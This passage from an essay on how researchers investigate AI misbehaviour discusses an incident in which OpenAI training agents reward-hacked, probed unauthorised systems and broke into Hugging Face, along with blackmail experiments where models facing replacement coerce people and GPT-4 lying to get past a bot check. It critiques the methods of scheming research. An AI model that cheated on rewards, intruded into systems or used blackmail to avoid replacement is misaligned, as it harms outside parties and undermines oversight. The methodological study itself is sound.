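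OpenAI also looked for causes in the model's training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to use. Both behaviours became more common as training continued. The rewards are a likely cause, but the model's abilities and other things also changed during training. OpenAI could test this by training a version without those rewards. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope of the August investigation.

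### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, which produced many of the rates in the previous section, warn that claims about AI motives may be false positives. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with human intentions, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but her trainers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm for the research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realizing it.

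Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on AI. In the well-known story of GPT-4 hiring a person online and lying to get help with a test designed to keep out bots, a researcher had suggested the website and operated it for the model. Many studies also lack a control condition, or treat any departure from perfect behaviour as evidence of scheming, although models make ordinary mistakes too. For example, wavering looks sinister when a model receives conflicting instructions about shutting down, so Summerfield and colleagues suggest checking whether the model wavers just as much when told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better.

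Their criticism applies mainly to claims about motives and frequency. One genuine case is enough to show that a model can do something, and they quote a study of deception whose authors present a single example only as an "existence proof". They also accept anecdotes as illustrations if researchers report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

Later experiments added controls to the blackmail research, and the results partly support the critics. Macar and colleagues found that the motive the models stated had little effect on what they did. Kutasov and colleagues explain the behavior as the model continuing a dramatic story, which is close to the critics' argument that the scenario encouraged its own ending. But a model with access to real email could do harm while acting out a story, so this explanation is more useful for choosing a remedy than for reassurance.

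The Hugging Face incident is harder to dismiss as contrived. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and set impossible tasks, but it had not written an attack into the scenario, and the agents broke into a real company's systems. The criticism of anecdotes still applies to explanations of the incident, because they rely heavily on quotations that AI selected from an enormous record.

### When the rate doesn't rise

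The opposite mistake is to dismiss an incident because no rate has gone up. When OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the model that drove the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant. But the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

The total can hide such a change. Suppose a million runs contain 9,990 minor cases and 10 serious ones, and serious cases then rise to 100. The overall rate goes from 1.000% to 1.009%, a change smaller than the usual random variation, although serious cases have become ten times as common. An investigator who starts from one serious incident knows to count cases like it separately.

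A rate can also come too late to be useful. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff linked suspicious network activity to agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI now says some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last.

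An incident can be a serious warning without showing that such attacks are common. About 700 agents took part in this one, but they were not independent cases, because they read the same message board and more than 90% of the agents active on it during the attack soon joined in. For estimating how often such attacks happen, the incident is closer to a single event than to 700.

### What AI researchers lack, and what they can rerun

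Storyline studies of weather rest on well-understood thermodynamics, so Pall and colleagues could compare their simulations with an expected increase in rain. No comparable law predicts how much a threat should increase the probability of blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues began with several plausible explanations and were surprised by how well some of the training worked. AI researchers have so little theory to constrain them that they are at greater risk of telling the "just-so stories" that Lloyd and Shepherd warn about.

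Shepherd's advice to assume that the frequency of the weather pattern hasn't changed is also hard to apply to AI. People keep giving agents new tools and longer tasks, so situations that were once very rare may quickly become common.

AI researchers can repeat their experiments on the real system, whereas climate scientists can rerun only a model of the atmosphere, and any error in that model affects their results. If a developer has kept an AI model and the prompt, researchers can run the same model hundreds of times, changing one suspected cause after another. This is much easier for the blackmail scenario than for the Hugging Face incident, which involved about 1,200 interacting agents over several days and another company's live systems.

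Even in a simple scenario, changing the prompt may change more than the suspected cause. Pall and colleagues worried that almost any change might weaken a record storm. The table gives three possible examples of the same problem in AI experiments.

| Change | Intended test | What else might change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI another name | Whether the character that Anthropic trained restrains the model | How much the prompt reads like fiction |
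| Removing the threat of replacement | Whether the threat causes blackmail | Whether the model recognizes a test |
| Adding a sentence of doubt to the reasoning | Whether doubt prevents blackmail | Whether the text still resembles the model's own |

Macar and colleagues demonstrated the last problem by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns, into models' chains of thought. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains of thought had almost no effect on average, and the models often ignored or quickly abandoned them. Similar sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. A researcher who had used only handwritten sentences would have wrongly concluded that doubt makes no difference.

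Researchers can check for such side effects by also changing details that should not matter. Suppose removing the threat lowers the blackmail rate from 80% to 10%, while changing the fictional company's name lowers it only to 75%. The threat then very probably matters. If the new company name lowered the rate to 15%, the scenario would be so sensitive to small changes that the first result would be weak evidence about the threat.
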